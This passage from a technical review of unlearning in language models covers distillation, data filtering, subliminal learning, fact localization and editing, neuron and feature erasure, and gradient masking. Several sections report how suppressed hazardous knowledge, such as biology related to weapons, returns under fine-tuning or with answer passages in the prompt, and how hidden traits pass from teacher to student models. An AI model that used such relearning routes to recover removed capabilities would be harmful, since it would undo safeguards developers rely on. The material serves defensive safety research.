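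Google had trained the model on two trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues didn't have that data, and repaired the model with 300 million tokens of other text, 0.015% of the original amount. This was too little to repair heavier damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU, while repaired models scored 37% with α at 0.35 and 25%, the score expected from guessing, with α at 0.6.

Lee and colleagues expect that a company with its own training data and more compute would do better. That's plausible, but if the repair took 35% of the pretraining data, as in the language test, it would use 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as the researchers used. UNDO's best results come from small models that they had trained themselves, and it's uncertain how the compute required changes with model size.

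### Filtering the data first

Evidence from larger models supports the alternative of never teaching the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The first stage of their filter flags any document with at least two terms from a list of specialist words. A small classifier can then select which flagged documents to drop. Their stricter filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total.

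The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the biology texts that accompany WMDP for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, redirects a model's activations on harmful text much as RMU does. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

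This is still a limited test. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. They think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with such passages in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts.

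Still, these results weaken one argument for unlearn-and-distill. Lee and colleagues say that labelling all the pretraining data is often infeasible, but O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the training compute. Running a teacher as large as the student adds about a third to that compute. If a developer has to train a network from random weights anyway, and simple rules can find the unwanted text, filtering probably takes less compute than distillation. Distillation looks more useful when suppressing a skill is easier than finding all the text that teaches it.

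With either approach, a developer who has removed biology and later wants to remove chemistry has to pay for another round of training, which is one reason for interest in gradient masking as an alternative.

### What the teacher's outputs can pass on

Unlearn-and-distill also assumes that the teacher doesn't pass on the suppressed skill through its outputs. Subliminal learning makes this assumption less certain. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model trained only on lists of numbers from a teacher instructed to love owls came to name the owl as its favourite animal. The preference transferred when the two models had the same base model, but Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect between models with independent initial weights.

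A short calculation shows why the starting weights might matter. Suppose that the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + v, where v is a small change. Let J be the table that lists how much each output changes with each weight, for some training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJv. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by v:

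vᵀ(ηJᵀJv) = η‖Jv‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student started from other weights, its table J would be different, and the result could be positive or negative. Training therefore doesn't systematically move a fresh student towards the teacher's weights, and there is no particular reason to expect the student to acquire skills dormant in them.

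The same calculation suggests a weakness in UNDO. The damaged copy keeps part of the teacher's weights, so distillation may pull it back towards a network that still has dormant knowledge of Korean. This pull should weaken as the damage increases, which fits the finding that a higher α gives more robust removal. But the calculation is accurate only for small differences in weights, and the damage in UNDO is large.

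Most work on subliminal learning concerns preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests a skill, which is closer to the problem of unlearning. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy, answered instructions unrelated to counting. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on these answers, although it stayed far below the teacher. A control student, trained on the base model's own answers, scored 26.6%. The teacher's answers made no real difference to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

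Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

Transfer doesn't strictly require shared weights, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for that animal than any control, and in those cases the probability of naming it rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise among them of 0.8 points.

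The difference largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, as they do in unlearn-and-distill. A preference for bears then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the transfer came through the probabilities that the teacher gave to animal names, even though the text mentioned no animals. When Tang and colleagues left these names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished between two models of different sizes.

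Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that it arises only with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this by showing that training all the weights can also transfer a preference when there is far more data. In their tests on the same data, a model with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a model with all its weights trained. Distillation for unlearning trains all the weights on a great deal of data, so it may not be immune.

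A teacher's probabilities can also reveal information it has memorized. For example, if a teacher gives each point (x₁, x₂) the score 2x₁ − x₂, its scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 2 and −1, which are its two weights. A student of the same form that matches these two scores will match the teacher's score at every other point, including points whose labels the teacher memorized and the student was not trained on.

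Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found the same effect in small neural networks. They had a teacher memorize random labels from three classes, then trained students on 60% of the points. Students trained on only the labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, no better than guessing, while those trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50% right. In a small network that had memorized sums, students could recover all the held-out answers.

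These teachers had not unlearned anything. A student that accurately copied a well-suppressed teacher would copy the suppression too. The danger is a teacher that gives an answer in one context but not in another, like the unlearned models from which Gupta and colleagues extracted answers by rewording the questions. Training the student from random weights protects against knowledge that survives only in the teacher's weights, but not against knowledge that still appears in the teacher's outputs.

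### The cost of removing something small

Korean made up half of the original model's training data, which is much more than most people would want to remove. A smaller target would not reduce UNDO's compute in proportion, because UNDO damages every weight regardless of the target. Removing one author with α at 0.6 would damage the model's English just as much, and that damage would still need repair. The 60–80% figure is therefore specific to UNDO and a poor guide to the compute needed to remove a phone number.

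These experiments also do not test Lee's premise that removal takes more compute when more structure has to change. A test could repeat the language experiment with Korean as 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the training data, and find the least compute that makes each model relearn as slowly as its oracle. The existing results only hint that the premise is right. Removing Korean required less damage than removing arithmetic operations, and Korean and English, which have different scripts, probably share less structure than the four operations do. But the models also differed in size and training, which could explain the result.

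The experiments also don't establish the minimum amount of retraining needed for removal. Training on outputs left the old structure in place, while damaging all the weights and then repairing them worked. A method that damaged only the relevant weights might need much less repair. Michaud and colleagues' small networks robustly lost a skill after a modest amount of further training, but they had to keep only one other skill.

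Some distillation methods use less compute and don't need a new or damaged network. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave as it would if every prompt began with an instruction to withhold the unwanted knowledge. When the instruction was only in the prompt, telling the model to ignore it raised its score on Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the normal 40. The distilled model's score stayed low. However, this tests only resistance to prompts. The oracle-matching experiment gives reason to expect much less resistance to relearning if the student keeps its old weights. *SHRED* (2026), which trains a model on an altered version of its own predictions, reports resistance to brief training on the forget set. Comparing it with an oracle over longer training would be useful.

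Damaging the weights more selectively may be the better way to reduce the compute needed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the total distance an unlearning method moves the weights does not reliably predict how well the model resists relearning. A better predictor is whether the changes fall mainly on weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for the retain set. Someone who could identify the forget-set weights might damage them heavily and leave little else to repair.

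## Finding and editing the weights that hold knowledge

In ordinary training, nobody decides where a network stores a fact or a skill, so researchers who want to change only the relevant weights must first find them, which they call localization. Their results conflict, partly because some check only whether the model still gives the answer, while others also check how easily the answer can be recovered.

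### Tracing a fact through the layers

Most language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model finally calculates the next token. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons,

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i for the current text and vᵢ is a fixed list of weights, the neuron's value vector. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that these layers work as memories. The text determines which neurons become active, and their value vectors supply the content.

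Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for individual facts in these layers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, starts by running a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saving the activations at every layer and token. A second run adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. The researchers then repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at a single point:

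effect = p(Paris, one point restored) − p(Paris, noisy run)

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one point raises it to 0.6, that point has an effect of 0.5. For feed-forward layers, the largest effects were in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues then edited one of these middle layers to replace the fact. Let k be the activations that the subject's name produces in the layer, W the matrix that turns them into the layer's output, and v the output that would lead to a new answer, such as "Rome". The edited weights are

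W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

and C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. For the subject's own activations the layer now outputs exactly v. For other activations k′, the output changes by uᵀk′/uᵀk times as much, and the purpose of C is to keep this fraction small for common patterns. Suppose that k is (1, 1) and that ordinary text mostly activates the first neuron, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then u is (1/9, 1), and a text with activations (1, 0) receives 10% of the change. Without C it would receive 50%.

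### Successful edits in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), found that they could change how a model stores a fact by editing weights in a different place from where tracing had located it. They argue that success at localizing a fact is uncorrelated with success at editing it, which would mean that tracing doesn't show where editing will work best.

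One simple explanation is that a later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added to the running total. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 units in favour of "Paris". Editing layer 6 to add nothing can change the answer, and so can editing layer 20 to subtract 3. But after the second edit, layer 6 still supplies "Paris" to the layers in between. The location of the edit might therefore matter little for changing an answer but a good deal for removing the knowledge behind it.

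A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact was stored. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch developed a way to find the best possible edit at any chosen location. They give an example where the editing evidence looks strong although the location is clearly wrong.

Boglioni and colleagues call it circular to check one localization method against another, because this measures only whether the two methods agree. Two methods that both favour the most active neurons would agree even if the fact were stored elsewhere. To check a method independently, researchers need to know in advance where a fact is stored. They can arrange this by teaching a model something new while letting only chosen weights change.

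### Tests with a known location

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of neurons and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. They then scored five localization methods by the share of these neurons that each method found.

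A second test used passages that the models had memorized in their original training, and nobody knows where in the network these are stored. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method picked and checked whether the model could still recite the passage. The five methods ranked in the same order in both tests, which is good evidence that they detect something real. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons picked by the best method made Pythia-6.9B forget an average of 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage.

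However, switching off these neurons also disrupted other memorized passages, whichever of the five methods had chosen the neurons. The passages evidently share neurons, but they may still be separable, because with superposition two passages can use different directions across the same neurons. In that case, switching off whole neurons is too imprecise to remove only one passage. The test measured recitation only immediately after the neurons were switched off, so it doesn't show how quickly the passage would return with training.

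Several unlearning methods rely on localization. They identify the weights that matter most for the forget set and train only those. *SIMU* (2025) points out that most work on this approach includes experiments with models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and that its value for models that continue a text is largely unexplored.

Hwiyeong Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether localization improves unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, using 10% of the fictional authors in *TOFU* as the forget set. Three localization methods each selected the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant to these authors, and the researchers applied NPO only to those vectors. They scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, with higher scores being better. On OLMo, the three methods scored between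 0.51 and 0.54, while a random 10% of the value vectors scored 0.58. Random selection also scored higher on Llama, by a smaller margin. Two of the methods normally select units other than value vectors, so adapting them may have put them at a disadvantage.

The localization methods might have picked the wrong weights, so Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment where they knew which weights were right. They first trained a model on the authors it was meant to keep, then taught it the other authors while changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then unlearned those other authors by training either the same 10% or a different 10%.

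Knowing the true location made no detectable difference with any of the four unlearning methods. With NPO on Llama, for example, the score was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the other one. The researchers also trained each layer to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never learned about the authors, and training the wrong weights worked about as well as training the right ones. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of weights.

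That conclusion holds for the model's behaviour but not for removal. When the researchers trained the different 10%, the weights that held the knowledge of the forgotten authors did not change. Anyone who copied those weights into the model trained only on the other authors would recover the complete original model. The unlearning had only cancelled their effect by changing other weights, yet it scored as well as training the right ones. The scores depend on the model's outputs, so they could not reveal the difference. A relearning test might have, and Boglioni and colleagues ran one on models with known storage locations.

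### Editing the stage where a model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization does help if it targets the right stage of recall. When a model processes an athlete's name, some of its feed-forward layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the activations passed to later layers. Later parts of the network extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing tends to pick out this extraction stage because it identifies points with a large effect on the output. Editing there leaves the sport in the activations, so a question asked another way may still retrieve it.

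To find the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They took the lookup stage to be the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rises steeply. They then trained each model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, updating only those layers, while preserving other facts and performance on general text. For comparison, they repeated this training on an equal number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random, and on the whole network.

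All the edits used one sentence form, so Guo and colleagues also tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the athletes. Only the edits to the lookup stage carried over usefully to this format, and they beat the alternatives by more than 40%. In the relearning test, they retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after edits to the lookup stage and as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

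These percentages are hard to interpret because there were only three sports. A model with no knowledge of the athletes would guess about a third of them correctly. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge is gone, since the model may just be repeating the wrong answers it learned in the edit. The wrong answer was always one of the other two sports, so even after a perfect edit, anyone who knows how it was made can rule out the sport the model names and guess the true one half the time instead of a third.

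Classifiers trained on other athletes provide better evidence. After edits guided by causal tracing, they could still predict the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup stage, they predicted the original sport much less often and increasingly predicted the new one. This suggests that the lookup-stage edits changed the source of the information, as Guo and colleagues intended.

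It could also reconcile their results with those of Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues. The choice of weights may make little difference to how a model answers familiar questions but still affect how much knowledge remains in the model. But the relearning evidence comes from a single task. When Guo and colleagues edited a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered almost nothing, whichever weights they had changed. When they edited the facts about every athlete in one sport, the knowledge was too easy to relearn because the facts were no longer independent.

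### Cutting out neurons

Facts about athletes are a small target. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code, which is closer to the capabilities that Bruce Lee has in mind. They gave each neuron a score,

score = (average activity on code) / (average activity on other text + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. They deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated this up to 50 times. Recalculating helps because another part of a network often takes over the job of a deleted part.

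In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion weights, deleting enough neurons to lower accuracy on code by about 80% also lowered accuracy on other text by 20%. Deleting fewer neurons, so that accuracy on other text fell by 5%, lowered accuracy on code by only about 35%. Coding is therefore partly separable from the model's other abilities, but far from cleanly. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text, as one would expect if related skills share more neurons.

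Code was easier to separate in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, which were trained with dropout, than in Pythia, which was not. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that this makes neurons more specialized. They had expected the opposite, and the models differ in other ways too. But if their explanation is right, how much different abilities share neurons depends partly on how a network is trained.

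Pochinkov and Schoots think that pruning is more likely to erase a skill than to hide it, but they didn't run a relearning test because of the cost of retraining large models. In pruning experiments by Michaud and colleagues, further training often restored part of a skill that pruning had removed, which gives some reason to doubt that view.

### Cutting out features

If several kinds of knowledge share a neuron, an edit to part of its value vector should do less damage than deleting the whole neuron. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They apply it to the value vectors, so that each becomes a sum

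v = Σ m_f w_f

where w_f is the direction of feature f and m_f is its strength. To find the features for a concept such as Harry Potter, they look at which words each feature makes more or less likely, and then check the candidates by hand. For each of these features they also find M, its greatest strength in any value vector. Wherever m_f is at least τM, they replace it with −μM and rebuild the vector.

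Suppose a value vector contains the Harry Potter feature at strength 3 and a castle feature at strength 2. If M is 4 for Harry Potter, τ is 0.5 and μ is 1, the Harry Potter feature exceeds its threshold of 2 and becomes −4, while the castle feature stays at 2. A negative value suppresses the concept more strongly than zero would, but the edited weights still contain the concept's direction with the sign reversed, which someone could in principle look for.

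Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the edit with four other methods. To test relearning, they retrained each edited model on text about the concept, excluding any passage that contained an answer to the test questions. The scores below are percentages of the original model's scores.

| Model and method | Concept, after the edit | Related subjects | Concept, after retraining |
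|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, feature edit | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| Llama, feature edit | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |

MEMIT extends Meng and colleagues' edit to many facts at once. On Gemma, its edits held up under retraining about as well as the feature edit, but they did far more damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the removed concept was Harry Potter. The feature edit had the best combination of results on both models and left general knowledge almost intact.

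The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this method as reducing accuracy "surgically" to near-chance levels. This is a fair description of the edited models before retraining. After retraining on text that didn't contain the answers, they recovered more than half of their original accuracy. Some of this recovery may come from inference from the text, which an oracle could also do, but probably not all of it.

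For one concept on Gemma, the edit itself takes about a sixth of the computation RMU needs. Erasing ten concepts takes hardly more than erasing one. These figures exclude training the sparse autoencoder, which adds a good deal of computation but is needed only once per model. If better autoencoders made the edits durable, each removal could take very little computation, which would count against Bruce Lee's claim that removal must take a lot.

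How well the edit works depends on the autoencoder. It worked best for concepts with clear autoencoder features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which lacked them. Each rebuilt vector also contains a small error, so removing concepts that required editing many features tended to do more damage to the model's general knowledge. The method does not cover attention layers, which may also store some knowledge. Any of these limitations could explain why part of the knowledge returned.

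### Recitation, facts and reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a whole type of knowledge rather than a particular fact. They wanted to separate the weights a model uses to recite text from those it uses for more general work.

Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A single memorized passage has very high curvature in some directions, because a small change along them ruins the recitation, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose each of 100 passages has a curvature of 50 in a direction of its own and zero in the others' directions, and all 100 also depend on one shared direction with a curvature of 5. Averaged over the passages, each private direction has a curvature of only 0.5, while the shared one still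 has 5. Directions with low average curvature should therefore be the ones used for memorized material.

Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it from two smaller matrices. One, A, records which patterns of activation enter a layer together, and the other, G, records the same for the gradients at its output. If A has main directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and G has main directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ, they rewrite the layer's weights W as a sum of components:

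W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature of each component is approximately λᵢμⱼ. They keep components in order of curvature, highest first, until these account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest. For example, if G has strengths 3 and 1 and A has strengths 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first component alone makes up 60%, so they delete the other three.

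The researchers applied this to three of the layers in OLMo-2 7B. The edit had very different effects on different abilities:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Trivia with a relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| School-level maths problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
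| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Reciting famous quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 |

The edited model could still reason about information in the prompt almost as well as the original, but it had lost nearly all its ability to recite text verbatim. Its recall of facts declined by an amount between these two, and rare facts were affected most. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original, whereas accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. In one maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

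Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic performance fell so much. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either way, arithmetic seems to depend on narrowly used directions in the weights, while logic depends on widely shared ones. This is some evidence against the idea that everything in a dense network is equally entangled.

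The results suggest that verbatim text is easier to separate from reasoning than from facts and arithmetic. A publisher who wants a model to stop reciting books might accept that, but a company that needs the model to do arithmetic might not. The edit also removes recitation in bulk, so it cannot delete one novel and keep another. Nor does it show that anyone could remove a widely shared skill such as logic, which the method is designed to protect.

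Because the curvature edit works in bulk, it also reduced recitation of text that nobody had listed. Merullo and colleagues compared it with a method that learns which weights to switch off from examples of memorized passages. That method reduced recitation of similar passages to 6%, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations, which were not among the examples. The curvature edit needed no forget set, though the researchers used some memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

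It's less clear that the edit works because it uses curvature. A simpler edit, which deletes the weakest components of a weight matrix without measuring curvature, reduced recitation to 3.0% for passages and 17.5% for quotations, with about the same harm to general language modelling. On a smaller model with about a billion weights, the curvature edit did better on quotations, leaving 28% compared with 40% for the simpler edit. Recitation may have fallen partly because exact recitation is fragile and many kinds of damage disrupt it before other abilities.

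The method also worked on an image classifier that had learned wrong labels for 10% of its training photographs. Before the edit, the model gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of these photographs and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network already had the general ability to recognize these objects, and removing the memorized exceptions exposed it.

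Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training would bring many of them back. They tested persistence only by shifting the position of the prompts, which increased the average length of text that the edited language model recited exactly, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### Reading stored knowledge directly

In a large model, researchers have to infer what an edit left behind from classifiers or retraining. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this by using networks small enough to read. They trained two-layer networks to decide whether a logical formula is true, such as

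(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

Each bracketed group is a clause and represents one piece of knowledge. After training, some neurons have clearly positive weights on exactly the variables in one clause, so inspecting the weights shows which clauses the network has learned.

The researchers used three methods to make the networks forget one clause while still recognizing the others. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains the network further on the target clause and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The third was distillation into a student network trained only on data about the other clauses.

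They then compared the neurons' weights on the target clause with the original ones, using a measure that is 0 if the pattern is unchanged and 1 if it is unrelated. They also retrained the networks for up to 60 rounds and counted a clause as recovered when the network recognized 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table shows the median number of rounds for formulas whose clauses shared no variables.

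| Method | Change in pattern | Retraining on the target clause | Retraining on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 rounds | 37 rounds, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 rounds | 14 rounds, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 rounds | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector method left the clause plainly visible in the weights, although the networks no longer responded to it. Their changes were just large enough to stop the neurons from triggering the answer. The clause was suppressed rather than removed, and one can see this without retraining the networks.

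The distilled networks are harder to judge. The comparison matches neurons one by one, so a new network could hold the same clause in different neurons and still score about 1. The distilled networks also failed to recover the clause when the researchers retrained them on data that included all the clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new arrangement of weights makes it hard to add another clause. If so, slow relearning is partly due to that difficulty.

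Kodama and colleagues also tested whether retraining on other clauses restores the target by accident or by reversing the unlearning. For each neuron, they measured what fraction of the change during retraining lay along the same line as the change during unlearning. This fraction was nearly always close to 1, whereas random changes to a clause of four variables would give about 0.4 on average. They conclude that retraining tends to restore the original weights.

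This evidence is weaker than it looks. The four variables in a clause have interchangeable roles, so almost any training will move their weights up or down together, and the fraction will be close to 1 whatever the cause. The fraction also doesn't distinguish movement back towards the original weights from movement further away from them.

The recovery itself is more convincing. The distilled networks went through the same retraining on other clauses and never reached the 80% mark, which suggests that the other networks recovered the target clause from what was still in their weights. If retraining had only made networks answer "true" more often, the distilled networks could have reached 80% too, without any knowledge of the clause.

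## Experiments that control where knowledge is stored

Gradient masking lets researchers choose in advance which weights will store a piece of knowledge. They have used it to test whether unlearning lasts longer when it changes those weights, and whether it does less damage when the unwanted knowledge overlaps less with the model's other knowledge.

### How gradient masking works

For the examples whose effect they want to confine, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, change the ordinary training step as follows:

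1. The example passes through the whole network as usual, and the computer calculates the loss.
2. The computer works out the gradient for every weight.
3. It sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the designated part.
4. It updates the weights, so only the designated ones change.

Suppose a network has a general weight a and a designated weight b, and its output is (a + b)x. Initially a is 0.3 and b is 0, and a training example requires an output of 1 when x is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights by the same amount, to 0.65 and 0.35. Masked training, which updates only b, leaves a at 0.3 and raises b to 0.7. Setting b to zero after masked training returns the output to 0.3, its value before training, whereas doing so after ordinary training leaves it at 0.65.

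The mask limits which weights a training example can change, but the network can still use all its weights to answer. In the example above, b only has to reach 0.7 because a already supplies 0.3. In a language model, the designated weights can also build on spelling, grammar and general facts stored in other weights. So when researchers say they know where a fact is stored, they mean they know which weights changed when the model learned it.

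Shilov and colleagues adapted the technique from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, who block the gradient at the activations of chosen layers. If h stands for a layer's activations, the next layer receives

x = m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h)

The function stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the gradient, and the mask m is 1 where the gradient may pass and 0 where it may not. Since x always equals h, the forward calculation doesn't change. Shilov and colleagues prefer to mask the weights' gradients directly. Blocking gradients at the activations also alters the gradients of other weights, and the example can still change some weights outside the designated part.

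Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the pictures. They let the digits 0–4 train the network only through the first 16 numbers and the digits 5–9 only through the other 16, with a penalty that discouraged large values. They then trained a separate decoder on just the second half. It could reconstruct 5–9, but its output for 0–4 was nearly the same whatever the picture. Networks don't normally separate digits like this. When they trained a network on only one group of digits, its 32 numbers also held enough information to reconstruct the other group accurately.

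### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues used gradient masking to build *LACUNA*, two language models with personal data in known weights. They further trained OLMo models with one and seven billion weights on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with 3.4 billion tokens about synthetic people. They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights outside the last two layers, with no overlap between groups. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups supplied the people to forget, and the other three supplied the people to keep.

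The designated weights already held part of what the models had learned in pretraining, and training on ordinary text kept changing them, so setting all the forget groups' weights to zero would probably wreck the model. An unlearning method has to reverse particular changes to weights the model still uses. This is more like unlearning in an ordinary dense network than like deleting a spare module.

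The models memorized less than they did without masks, but their general ability hardly changed. With masks of 1% or 2%, they did not memorize enough for the experiment. The number of weights mattered much more than their arrangement. In preliminary tests, models memorized about as well with groups of whole neurons and attention heads as with groups of scattered weights. This suggests that a fact has no natural place in a network, and that training can store it almost anywhere that has enough room.

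Boglioni and colleagues measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights with a localization score, which is the probability that a random weight inside the forget groups' masks shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight outside them. The simplest sign is how far the weight moved. For example, if two weights inside moved by 0.05 and 0.02, and two outside moved by 0.03 and 0.01, the inside weight moved farther in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. A method whose changes are unrelated to the masks scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers also tried other signs, such as whether unlearning reversed the change made when the model learned the data, and used each method's best score.

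They tested three existing methods. SimNPO can change any weight. AlphaEdit extends MEMIT by restricting each edit to directions that should not affect other facts, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the network where the forget and retain sets differ. They also tested OracleGrad, a simple method that uses gradient ascent with ordinary training but changes only the weights in the forget groups' masks, which it is given. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model, where "match" is the percentage of tokens the model got right.

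| Method | Localization score | Match on forget set (%) | Match on retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

OracleGrad's high localization score is expected because it can only change weights inside the masks. SimNPO's result is more informative, since it made the model get most of the addresses it was meant to forget wrong while changing weights almost indiscriminately.

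The scores for AlphaEdit and MemFlex are harder to interpret. Both methods select whole layers or modules, so they could hardly have found a mask scattered evenly through all of them. Boglioni and colleagues also scored each method within only the parts it had edited, and the results were no better. If ordinary training concentrates facts in particular layers, the two methods might do better on ordinary models.

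Knowing the location was also associated with much less collateral damage in the larger model. SimNPO lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of personal data, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5 points. MemFlex lowered it no more than OracleGrad did, but left the model assigning a probability of 25% or less to correct answers about people it should have remembered, compared with over 99% after OracleGrad.

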